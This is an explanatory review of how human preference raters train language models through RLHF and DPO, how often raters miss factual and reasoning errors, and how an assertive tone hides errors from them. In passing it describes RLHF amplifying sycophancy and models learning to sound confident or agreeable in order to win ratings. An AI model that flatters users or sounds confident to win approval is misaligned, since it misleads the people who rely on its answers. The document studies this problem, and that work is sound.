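# Human preference raters: what errors they catch, and whether they reward fluency and confidence

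## What preference raters do and how their choices train a model

Companies train language models first on large amounts of text and then on judgements of their answers. Often, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. A program learns from many thousands of these choices, called preference data, to score new answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It depends on raters preferring the better answers. Raters can pick an answer because it is right, but also because it reads smoothly, sounds confident or agrees with the person who asked. Researchers have tried to measure how often each of these happens and how it affects models trained on the raters' choices.

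### The rating task

Suppose the question is what year Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Answer A is a single line that gives 1967 as the probable year and suggests that the reader check. Answer B gives the date as 3 September 1963, known as Dagen H, and describes how traffic stopped before dawn, crossed to the other side of the road and set off again. The correct year is 1967, but nearly everything else in B is true, including the day and month. 1963 is an easy mistake to make because the Swedish parliament voted for the change that year.

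The rater sees the question with the two answers side by side and has to say which is better. She has no reference answer, neither answer cites a source, and she may have about a minute. The choice is easy if she knows the date. Otherwise, she can look it up, if the job's rules allow it, or judge by the answers alone, and B sounds as if it was written by someone who knows the subject.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) logged the activity of 32 trained raters as they chose between pairs of chatbot answers, with "neutral" as a third option. Excluding idle pauses, the median judgement took 47 to 48 seconds and the mean 56 to 57. Those pairs came from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, and raters have been given more to read since then. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 40,000 comparisons collected for the chip maker NVIDIA, an answer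 averages about 1,700 characters and the conversation before it about 2,600. The conversation and both answers together come to roughly a thousand words, which take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, before any checking.

NVIDIA's raters also had unusually detailed instructions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness, and overall helpfulness. They ticked boxes for particular faults, such as "contains incorrect information". Then they compared the two answers on a six-point scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine but not a language model. They also had to skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset omits many questions where a confident error would do the user the most harm.

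Raters in other studies have far less to do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants used a five-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle, to show which answer they would prefer to receive, and could add a note. They could follow these instructions without checking facts such as dates.

### Who the raters are

Some raters are crowdworkers, hired by a company or research team from a general online pool. Some are contracted experts trained in the subject. Others are ordinary users who choose between two drafts in a chat product or vote on an open site such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from different models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compare three public datasets and point out how much the rater's role differs between them. Chatbot Arena's voters judge as real users. The crowdworkers behind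 Anthropic's dataset chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. A third dataset, Community Alignment, drew people from five countries to record a range of values. They argue that the recorded preference depends on who is asked and what the protocol asks them to judge, as well as on the two answers.

Pay varies even more than the role does. At the low end, *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers one cent per comparison to evaluate a method, not to train a commercial model. Three workers compared each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. At that rate, a worker who kept the pace of He and colleagues' raters would earn well under a dollar an hour, so the job only makes sense for someone who works much faster.

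Hourly work pays better. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet employees, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found a median wage of $15 an hour, or 25 cents per comparison if each takes a minute. Many of these workers have an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who do said it is often too short to do the task accurately. 87% said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably drew in people with complaints, and the sample includes content moderators and search raters as well as people who judge chatbots. The figures are a reason to doubt that raters generally have time to check facts, but we can't use them to estimate how many do.

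Other raters are experts. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, from January 2026, reports that the recruiting firm Mercor took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 to review and critique model output. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and a dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("What doctors and lawyers earn by training AI"), from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gives Mercor's average as $111 an hour, against $31 for AI trainers in general and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. All of those numbers come from Mercor, which has an interest in looking generous. The same article describes experts writing clinical cases or legal questions hard enough to make a model fail and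 then correcting its answer, which is quite different work from the Swedish traffic example.

### From choices to a trained model

Suppose four raters see the pair about Sweden and three of them choose B. To turn such records into a training signal, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often one answer beats the other. The standard version of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

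P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives one half. If r(A) is 0.4 and r(B) is 1.5, B's score is 1.1 higher, so A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(1.1)), or about 0.25, which matches the one vote in four that A received. Scores of 10.4 and 11.5 would fit the votes equally well, because only the gap between the scores matters.

A reward model is a program, usually itself a language model, that learns to produce such scores. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number. During training, the developers adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Because most pairs in the data have only a few votes, and the reward model will later score answers that no rater has seen, it has to learn general features that go with winning. These may include accuracy, but also length or a confident tone, and the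 data don't show which feature led to a given vote. The formula also doesn't account for who the rater is. All raters' choices are pooled, and He and colleagues object that this erases real differences in how individual people judge.

RLHF then puts the scores to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake the language model could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out what this procedure aims at in the ideal case. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

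(old probability) × exp(β × r)

where β stands for optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes towards reward and away from the starting model. Suppose the model can give only the two answers about Sweden, and at first gives each half the time. With the scores above and β at 1, it gives B three times as often as A. With β at 2 the odds are nine to one. So a three-to-one split among raters can become a stronger lean in the model than the raters themselves had.

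Developers can also use the reward model without retraining anything. In best-of-N, they draw N answers from the model, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. N, like β, controls how strongly the reward model's scores affect the output. If half of the model's answers resemble A, half resemble B, and those resembling B always score higher, a single draw gives the wrong year half the time, while best-of-4 gives it 15 times out of 16.

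Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. The trick is to run the last formula backwards. If ideal training would make an answer more likely by a factor that depends on its reward, then the factor by which a model has made the answer more likely reveals an implied reward:

r = (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant

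The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels out of the difference r(A) - r(B). Developers can put this expression straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model until it fits the raters' choices. With β at 1, fitting the three-to-one vote triples B's probability relative to A's, compared with where it started, which is the same result as RLHF. This method is simpler to run than RLHF, but it uses the same votes.

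Human choices are no longer the only source of such a signal. Wang and colleagues describe how, in 2023, the makers of two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, replaced human raters with the language model GPT-4. For mathematics, logic and competitive programming, developers have moved towards verifiable rewards, which are based on checks such as whether the final answer matches or the code passes a test. As of May 2025, Wang and colleagues still saw human feedback as necessary where no such check exists, as with writing an engaging story, and they noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data. Hiring continued in 2026, when Mercor's chief executive said demand from AI laboratories was three to four times what his firm could supply, according to Dagens PS. Human preferences also influence models indirectly, since developers often train or test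 AI judges against pooled human choices. What people reward in an answer therefore still matters for models that no longer learn directly from people's votes, though probably less in mathematics and code than elsewhere.

### Agreement, accuracy and preference

Reports on preference data often give a figure for agreement, which measures how closely raters match each other. Readers can easily mistake this for a measure of accuracy, but if all four raters had picked B, agreement would have been perfect and B's year would still have been wrong. Measuring accuracy, or whether a rater's judgement of an answer matches the facts, requires something from outside the ratings, such as a reference answer or a careful expert check. Even when a rater's judgement is accurate, the preferred answer may be incorrect, because a rater can know that B has the wrong year and still prefer it.

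High agreement between raters can partly reflect how the ratings were selected. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But they collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three closest together and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, so this selection accounts for part of the 0.89. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which didn't filter ratings this way, ten participants repeated comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden, and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. The sample is tiny, and the answers differed in how they used a person's stored history, which is largely a matter of taste. Still, raters who often change their own choices can't agree very closely with each other.

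Agreement also depends on what raters are looking for. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark specific errors in model answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Unlike a refusal, which anyone can see, a factual error such as a wrong year takes knowledge or a search to spot.

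The same study shows how an overall score can hide an error. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in a set of answers, and a separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The scorers may have noticed the factual errors but given them little weight, since a rater might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one wrong date to a correct line that explains nothing. Many scorers may also have missed the errors, because different people did the marking and the scoring.

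Telling these apart requires the same rater's judgments of truthfulness and overall preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged every pair, each rating the two separately. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, raters scored correctness before choosing. Such records can show when a rater marked A as more truthful but picked B. A reward model trained only on the final choice receives the same "B is better" label from this rater as from one who believed that Sweden switched in 1963.

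## How often raters catch factual and logical errors

Researchers measure how often raters miss mistakes by showing them answers with known errors and counting false acceptances, where a rater judges a wrong answer to be right. The results depend heavily on who is judging. When ordinary crowdworkers were tested, 38% of the texts that all three workers passed as accurate contained an error. Former mathematics olympiad contestants who graded proofs, often with an official solution beside them, probably passed around one wrong proof in ten.

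None of the participants in these tests worked under quite the same conditions as commercial raters. Most knew they were looking for errors, which should make them more alert than raters who only have to pick the answer they prefer. But companies often train their raters, and the crowdworkers with the worst results had no special training.

### Factual errors

Factual errors are easiest to catch when the rater has the source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article in which Neil Armstrong is 38 and Buzz Aldrin is 39, and a summary in which both are 39. A rater can spot this error by carefully comparing two short texts, without a search or special knowledge.

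Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge each of 400 pairs of texts. The workers had up to six minutes to decide whether the second text was consistent with the first, and had to give a short reason. To establish the correct labels, the researchers also ran the pairs through several language models. The researchers kept the dataset's original label if the models agreed with it, and two of them checked the pair if the models disagreed with it.

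The workers agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.07). They were also far too lenient. Their majority vote passed 76% of the texts as consistent, although fewer than 40% were consistent according to the original labels. All three workers passed about 145 of the texts, and about 55 of those contained an inconsistency. Unanimous votes to pass a text, which would look like strong evidence in a preference dataset, were therefore wrong more than a third of the time.

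Nahum and colleagues deliberately set a low bar for crowdworkers, requiring only 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%. Many workers didn't try, and the researchers rejected 1,163 submissions for reasons such as copied text or an explanation that contradicted the verdict. They kept collecting until they had 1,200 acceptable submissions. The results above come only from these, so obvious cheating doesn't explain them.

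Selecting crowdworkers more strictly may not be enough. The same researchers looked at SummEval, an existing dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries scored by both crowdworkers and experts. The crowdworkers needed 10,000 approved tasks to qualify. They agreed with each other nearly as well as the experts did (0.50 against 0.58 on a scale similar to kappa), but their scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores. The scores covered fluency, coherence and relevance as well as accuracy, so the low correlation doesn't measure missed factual errors alone. Still, a company that checked only how well these workers agreed with each other would have thought them about as good as experts.

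Experts also miss errors. Before settling the correct labels, the two authors independently judged 222 pairs on which the models and the original label disagreed. These pairs were probably harder than average. The authors agreed on 75.7% of them at first and 93.2% after discussion. Of the changes, 69% were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one author had found an error that the other had missed.

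Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked the human labels in an existing set of summaries and found that the annotators had missed errors. They had a language model suggest as many possible errors as it could, then checked each suggestion against the source text. Of 500 summaries that the annotators had labelled as consistent with the source, 128 contained at least one error. Across the whole sample, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, partly because annotators who had noticed one error in a summary left others out. The earlier project collected explanations to help people revise summaries, so its annotators had less reason to list every error, but that doesn't explain why they found none in those 128 summaries.

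Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, too, marked fewer factual errors than experts did. But people also report errors that aren't there. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying task marked errors in machine-written texts. The researchers rechecked 108 of these marks and judged only 45.3% correct. When a rater compares two answers, a false alarm can do as much harm as a missed error, because it can turn the rater against a correct answer.

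### Errors in programming answers

A reader can often test a programming answer by running the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) studied how often people catch errors when they can do this. They showed 12 people with programming experience, 11 of them students, questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. For each question, participants judged one answer by ChatGPT and one by a human, identically formatted, without knowing which was which. The researchers checked ChatGPT's eight answers against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other online sources, and found five incorrect.

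Each participant had 20 minutes. They could search the web and run code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39.34% of the time. On average, they rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's answers 3.21. They still preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of those preferred answers were incorrect.

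The 77% is less bad than it sounds, because five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, and someone who picked among them at random would have chosen a wrong one about 62% of the time. Participants made 56 comparisons and chose ChatGPT only about 20 times, so the gap between 62% and 77% is about three choices. The 39% is more informative, but it also comes from only 12 people and a few wrong answers.

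The figure is also dated, because the researchers used the free version of ChatGPT from 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5. They found errors in 52% of its answers to a larger set of 517 questions. Some of the errors were crude, such as a loop whose condition could never be true. Newer models make fewer such errors, and those that remain may be harder to see. Comparable tests of ordinary programmers with models from 2025 or 2026 appear to be scarce, and the better recent evidence comes from mathematics and from experts.

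### Errors in reasoning

A logical error is a step that doesn't follow from what came before. Suppose an answer contains this argument: all trains from platform 2 are late, this train is late, so it must have left from platform 2. The rater has to notice that trains from other platforms may be late too, because she can't find the error by looking something up.

Published tests of how well ordinary crowdworkers catch factual and logical errors seem to be very rare. Researchers who need people to check reasoning step by step usually hire graduates, and often give them help. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) used people at master's and doctoral level. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) used people with degrees, who were trained to check a language model's verdicts on steps in mathematical solutions and given the correct final answer and the model's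 reasons. Preference raters usually have neither the answer nor the reasons. These choices suggest that researchers doubt that crowdworkers could do the job, but they don't show how many errors crowdworkers would miss.

The raters in *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) were more like those a company might use. The researchers collected language models' step-by-step solutions to science and logic problems and asked people to mark the first wrong step or declare the whole solution sound. The raters for the logic problems came from an annotation company, had bachelor's degrees, and had to complete training and pass a test. Three people judged each solution, and the published set contains 3,595 solutions on which at least two of them agreed.

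All three annotators agreed on 92% of the solutions to inductive problems, which require inferring a general rule from examples, but on only 72% of the solutions to problems that mixed several kinds of reasoning. The other seven categories fell in between. These figures apparently describe the labels after the annotators had seen and debated each other's verdicts, so their first verdicts must have differed more. The figures also measure agreement rather than accuracy, because no answer key existed for where a solution first went wrong and the annotators' verdicts became the key.

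The most useful numbers on expert raters come from the grading of mathematical proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote for competition problems. The 13 judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They labelled each proof correct or incorrect and gave a written reason. They could compare the proof with an official solution where one was available, and they could decline a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise.

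About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues turn this into an estimate of how often a single judge is wrong. Call that probability p. Two judges agree if both are right, which has probability (1 - p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p². So

0.904 = (1 - p)² + p²

Multiplying out gives 2p² - 2p + 0.096 = 0. The solutions are about 0.05 and 0.95. A p of 0.95 would mean that olympiad mathematicians are nearly always wrong, so p is about 5%.

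This calculation assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently, so that one judge's slip makes the other's no more likely. That is doubtful. Some flaws are obvious and some are very well hidden, and a hidden flaw is likely to get past both judges. It's easy to see how much depends on this. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. On average, then, a judge's error rate is half the disagreement rate plus the share of proofs that both judges get wrong, which we can call c:

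error rate = 0.048 + c

Having two judges grade each proof shows how often each judge is wrong while the other is right (4.8% of proofs). It doesn't show how often both are wrong, because two judges who miss the same flaw agree with each other. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.3% of proofs, and each judge's error rate would be about 5%. If both were wrong on 5% of proofs, each judge's error rate would be almost 10%, but they would still agree on 90.4% of proofs. The 5% error rate is therefore close to the lowest that fits the data.

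The agreement rate is also an average over correct and incorrect proofs. The coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which can only happen when the proof contains one. The judges labelled 57% of the proofs incorrect. If all their mistakes were overlooked errors in these proofs, the agreement rate implies that a judge passes about 9% of incorrect proofs, and more if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

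After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed possible problems without giving a verdict. They said it helped them find errors, but it may also have drawn two judges to the same suspicious passages and away from the same real flaw, which would raise c. A rater without a reference solution, a list of possible problems or an olympiad background would presumably miss many more errors.

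Graders can be more consistent when the work is simpler and the marking scheme more detailed. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a second evaluator mark 50 high-school exam answers without seeing the first evaluator's scores. Both used the same rubric, which listed how many points each step earns. The two evaluators gave the same score to 41 answers and differed by one point on the other nine. These were students' answers rather than a language model's, and the evaluators could both have missed the same errors. But a grader who awards points step by step has to look at every step, while a rater choosing between two answers can easily skip some.

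Checking university-level proofs takes far more effort. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBench*, recruited 48 evaluators, all with at least some doctoral-level coursework in mathematics or theoretical computer science, to grade more than 1,300 proofs by models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They matched evaluators to problems in their own fields, assigned two to each problem where possible and brought in a third to settle disagreements. The evaluators scored each proof on a six-level scale, justified the score and marked where the errors were. The grading took more than 1,000 hours, or about three quarters of an hour per proof. At that rate, a company could check only a small part of the comparisons it uses to train a model.

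### What makes errors hard to catch

Checking an answer takes longer than reading it. Kabir and colleagues observed that their participants often missed an error when finding it meant running code or going through long documentation. All 12 ran code from at least one answer, but they got through about five questions each in 20 minutes, which left about two minutes per answer. The researchers spent about 216 hours labelling their 517 answers, or 25 minutes per answer. That included designing the labels and judging other qualities, such as wordiness, but establishing whether an answer was right still took them several times as long as the two minutes participants had.

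Checking facts can also take longer than raters usually spend. An answer with a dozen names, dates and figures might need a dozen searches, which would take six minutes at half a minute each. The raters whose activity He and colleagues logged typically chose between two answers in under 50 seconds. Raters can save time by checking only what looks suspicious, but they will often miss a wrong date in an otherwise accurate answer.

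People who know a subject can recognise some errors without searching, though the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. In interviews, six of Kabir and colleagues' 12 participants blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise. Yet the researchers found no significant relationship between how familiar participants said they were with a topic and whether they missed errors on that topic. A study this small would detect only a very large effect, and people may also misjudge what they know.

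*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) gives another reason to be wary of self-reported expertise. Participants decided whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Among native English speakers from the crowdwork platform Prolific, self-described experts in English were right 68.5% of the time and the others 69.0%. Local students who had learned English as a second language were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the platform's question about expertise in English didn't make clear that they meant linguistics. Resolving pronouns isn't the same as finding errors, but a company that selects raters with a tick-box question could make the same mistake.

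Verified expertise is probably worth more. Dekoninck and colleagues chose their judges by competition record, and Gonzalez and colleagues matched theirs to the fields in which they had published. Neither group tested how crowdworkers would do on the same answers with the same amount of time. Nahum and colleagues did compare experts with crowdworkers on the same material, though their experts were also the authors who settled the correct labels. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), five specialists who reviewed a model's answers to questions about research papers worried that some false statements were plausible enough to mislead a non-expert. Their worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often non-experts are fooled.

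Length alone doesn't explain Sun and colleagues' results, although a longer answer gives raters more places to miss an error. Their annotators agreed least often on mixed-reasoning problems, which had the shortest solutions, averaging eight steps. They agreed more often on deductive problems, which averaged 21 steps, and more often still on physics problems, which averaged about 13. The difficulty of judging each step seems to have mattered more than the number of steps. However, these annotators had to find the first wrong step, which forced them to read in order, while a rater who only has to choose an answer can skim.

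### Whether time, pay and instructions help

Longer time limits help only if raters use the time. Nahum and colleagues allowed six minutes per pair, but the average submission took two minutes and 20 seconds. Accepted submissions took three minutes on average, so rejected ones must have taken about a minute and 40 seconds. Careful workers tend to be slower, but forcing a careless worker to wait wouldn't necessarily make her careful. A proper test would randomly assign raters to different time limits and compare how many errors they caught.

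The effect of pay is just as hard to assess. Nahum and colleagues spent $572, including two small pilots, to collect 1,200 accepted judgements. That is at most 48 cents each, or about $9.50 an hour at three minutes per judgement. A fixed fee rewards speed over checking, but the researchers didn't try a higher one, so we can't tell from their data whether higher pay would have made the judgements more accurate. The comparisons that developers pay experts to make don't settle the question either, because they differ in too many other ways.

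Practice looks more promising, since crowdworkers who judged more of Nahum and colleagues' pairs were more accurate. They may have learned from the task, or those who kept going may have been more conscientious from the start. Either way, a company would have reason to keep good raters for longer. Most workers in this test left after a few pairs, and even the experienced ones were less accurate and less consistent than the language models.

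Clear instructions can settle what counts as an error. For example, two competent judges can disagree about whether a proof that skips a routine calculation is incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues tested their guidelines with four experienced judges on about 300 proofs, then revised them to specify which omissions were acceptable. This should remove some disagreements, but most of the remaining ones arose because a judge had missed an error, and the researchers concluded that better instructions couldn't fix that.

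Fatigue plausibly makes raters miss more errors. The 13 proof judges averaged about 15 proofs each per day over four weeks, counting weekends. But there is little direct evidence on tired raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) report that most public evidence of psychological strain among data workers comes from content moderation and labelling harmful material, with much less from preference ranking. They suggest that strain could carry over when the same people move between these tasks, and they propose ways to test for this but don't measure it.

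Their argument does explain why hiring more raters might not help. Errors caused by tiredness tend to cancel out over many votes if they favour different answers, but not if tired people err in the same direction, for example by accepting whatever looks complete. Suppose fresh raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time and tired raters 60%, and half of the votes come from tired raters. The correct answer will then get about 70% of the votes. Collecting ten times as many votes under the same conditions would only measure that 70% more precisely.

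A second reader who explains her verdict may help more than one who only votes. When Nahum and colleagues' two experts discussed their disagreements, most of the verdicts they changed were changed to recognise an inconsistency, as one would expect if one expert had shown the other an error. In Sun and colleagues' procedure, when three annotators disagreed, each saw the others' verdicts and reasons and could accept them or argue back over two rounds.

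Sun and colleagues dropped about 15% of their solutions, either because no two annotators agreed or because the annotators had approved the reasoning even though the final answer was wrong. The researchers could catch the wrongly approved solutions only because they had reference answers to compare them with.

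## How confident tone, length and polish sway raters

A rater with little time and no reference answer has to judge from the answers alone, and their style can sway her. She may notice an error and still prefer that answer because it reads better, or the style may make her less likely to notice the error. Asking raters about accuracy separately from preference helps with the first problem but not the second.

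Long before chatbots existed, psychologists found that the way a statement is presented can affect whether people believe it. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true somewhat more often. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) found that listeners believed trivia less when they heard it in a foreign accent, even though the speakers were only reciting what someone else had written. The usual explanation is fluency, meaning that a statement feels truer when it takes little effort to process.

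### What lowers an overall score

Hosking and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of these effects in ratings of language models. In their first experiment, crowdworkers judged 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. Refusals lowered overall scores much more than factual errors did.

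One group of crowdworkers looked for ten types of error, while another only gave overall scores. Seven of the types were harmful content, bad grammar, repetition, bad formatting, off-topic content, refusals of reasonable requests, and wording that implied the writer was a person, such as an offer to make a phone call. The other three concerned truth and logic: factual errors, inconsistencies with the request (such as a summary that changes a figure in the article) and contradictions within the text.

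The researchers estimated the effect of each error type, holding the others constant, using the lasso, a kind of regression that sets very small effects to zero. Six of the ten types had nonzero effects, including inconsistencies and factual errors, which both had much smaller effects than refusals. The other four types were also the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of texts, so we can't conclude that raters don't mind them.

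The regression may understate how much raters mind factual errors. It relied on crowdworkers to mark the errors, and they miss many. If some of the texts counted as error-free contained errors, the score gap between texts with and without errors would look smaller than it is.

A second test in the same experiment suggests that the marks weren't independent of the raters' general impression. Some pairs included a distractor, a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. The raters were paying attention, since they scored the distractor lower more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked it as less relevant, and they didn't mark it as more repetitive or worse formatted. But they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory.

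Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed an early impression that the text was bad and then expected it to contain errors. Some raters may instead have read "factually incorrect" as "the wrong answer to this question", despite the instructions. But that wouldn't explain why they also saw more contradictions within the text. If early impressions do affect later judgments, separate scores for correctness and helpfulness will partly measure the same thing.

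Looking for errors also changed what raters rewarded. When crowdworkers marked errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the errors more closely than those of the group who only gave a score. So a company could probably get its raters to give more weight to accuracy by having them check for errors before they choose, though this wouldn't help with errors they miss.

### How an assertive tone hides errors

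In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers by giving the models instructions that the raters never saw. One told the model to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. A third asked for simple language, as if for a child, and a fourth for long words and technical terms. The models wrote 1,500 answers in all, some without these instructions. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored overall quality, marked errors and rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

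The instructions might have changed how many errors the answers really contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. They treated their own marks as the expert judgement and compared the crowdworkers' marks with them. The table shows the percentage of answers each group marked, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, authors |
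|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers marked too few errors in all three kinds of answer, but the shortfall was far larger for assertive answers. Even if all their marks were right, they caught only about one in eleven of the factual errors in assertive answers, compared with a little over half in cautious ones. Their marks also put the three kinds of answer in the opposite order of accuracy from the authors' marks, with assertive answers the most accurate instead of the least.

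The evidence for the opposite order is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples across five settings, which is about 60 answers in each, or fewer after removing refusals. The 24.6% represents about 14 answers and the 12.5% about six, so chance could account for much of the difference in true error rates. They also noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

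The raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little reason to take long over it. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read two answers and look for seven types of error in each. (The researchers had dropped the three rarest types.)

Raters also overlooked repetition, which anyone can find by reading, so lack of time to look things up can't be the whole explanation. The authors found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, and the crowdworkers found it in 1.2%. For answers written without any instruction, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. The counts are small again, but they fit the idea that people read assertive answers less critically.

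Complex language had a weaker effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, which isn't a significant difference. The authors found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively. So the complex answers in this set were somewhat more accurate, but the crowdworkers' ratings barely reflected that.

Assertiveness had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers marked an answer as contradicting itself, but the experiment had too few contradictory answers to detect raters missing them. The authors' percentages correspond to about one such answer in each of three settings and none in the other two. The result is therefore not evidence that raters still catch logical errors when the tone is confident.

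### Whether raters prefer assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues also compared the assertiveness ratings with other raters' overall scores and found a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For complexity, the correlation was 0.53. Both are strong for human judgements, but they don't show that tone caused the high scores. The researchers point out that good answers may simply come across as more assertive.

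Two details of the study make that explanation more plausible. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a persuasive answer is likely to be good in other respects. Also, one of the three tasks was to write a compelling product description, where an assertive tone is part of what the user asked for.

The hidden instructions meant to change tone also changed content. Told to be cautious, a model called Command answered a question about sloe gin by saying it didn't know much about it and explaining how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater would have good reason to score this below a sloe gin recipe, regardless of its tone. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. A cleaner experiment would keep every claim the same and change only the words that express confidence.

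The comparison of missed errors is stronger evidence than the correlation, but its experts were the authors, who knew what they expected to find. They also couldn't judge the answers blind, because an assertive answer is easy to recognise. They describe their marks as a useful estimate rather than an unbiased one. Only a large bias could have produced the whole gap between 2.2% and 24.6%, but a smaller one could have widened it.

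The models studied all date from 2023. Newer models make fewer errors in tasks like these, so raters have fewer to miss. Raters may have changed too, since many people have now seen a chatbot be confidently wrong. Psychology research suggests that people's tendency to be swayed by style predates the models, but its size in 2023 isn't a good estimate of its size now.

Hosking and colleagues also compared models. At a given quality score, raters found Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, more assertive than the other models. Command 52B was less assertive than its quality scores would suggest. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. But the two models differ in size, data and much else, and two of the three authors worked at Cohere, the company that makes Command. The comparison does show that high scores don't require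 an especially assertive tone.

### What hedging costs an answer

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the chatbot or look up the answer later. Because the reply broke off before the answer, they could judge the reply only by its wording.

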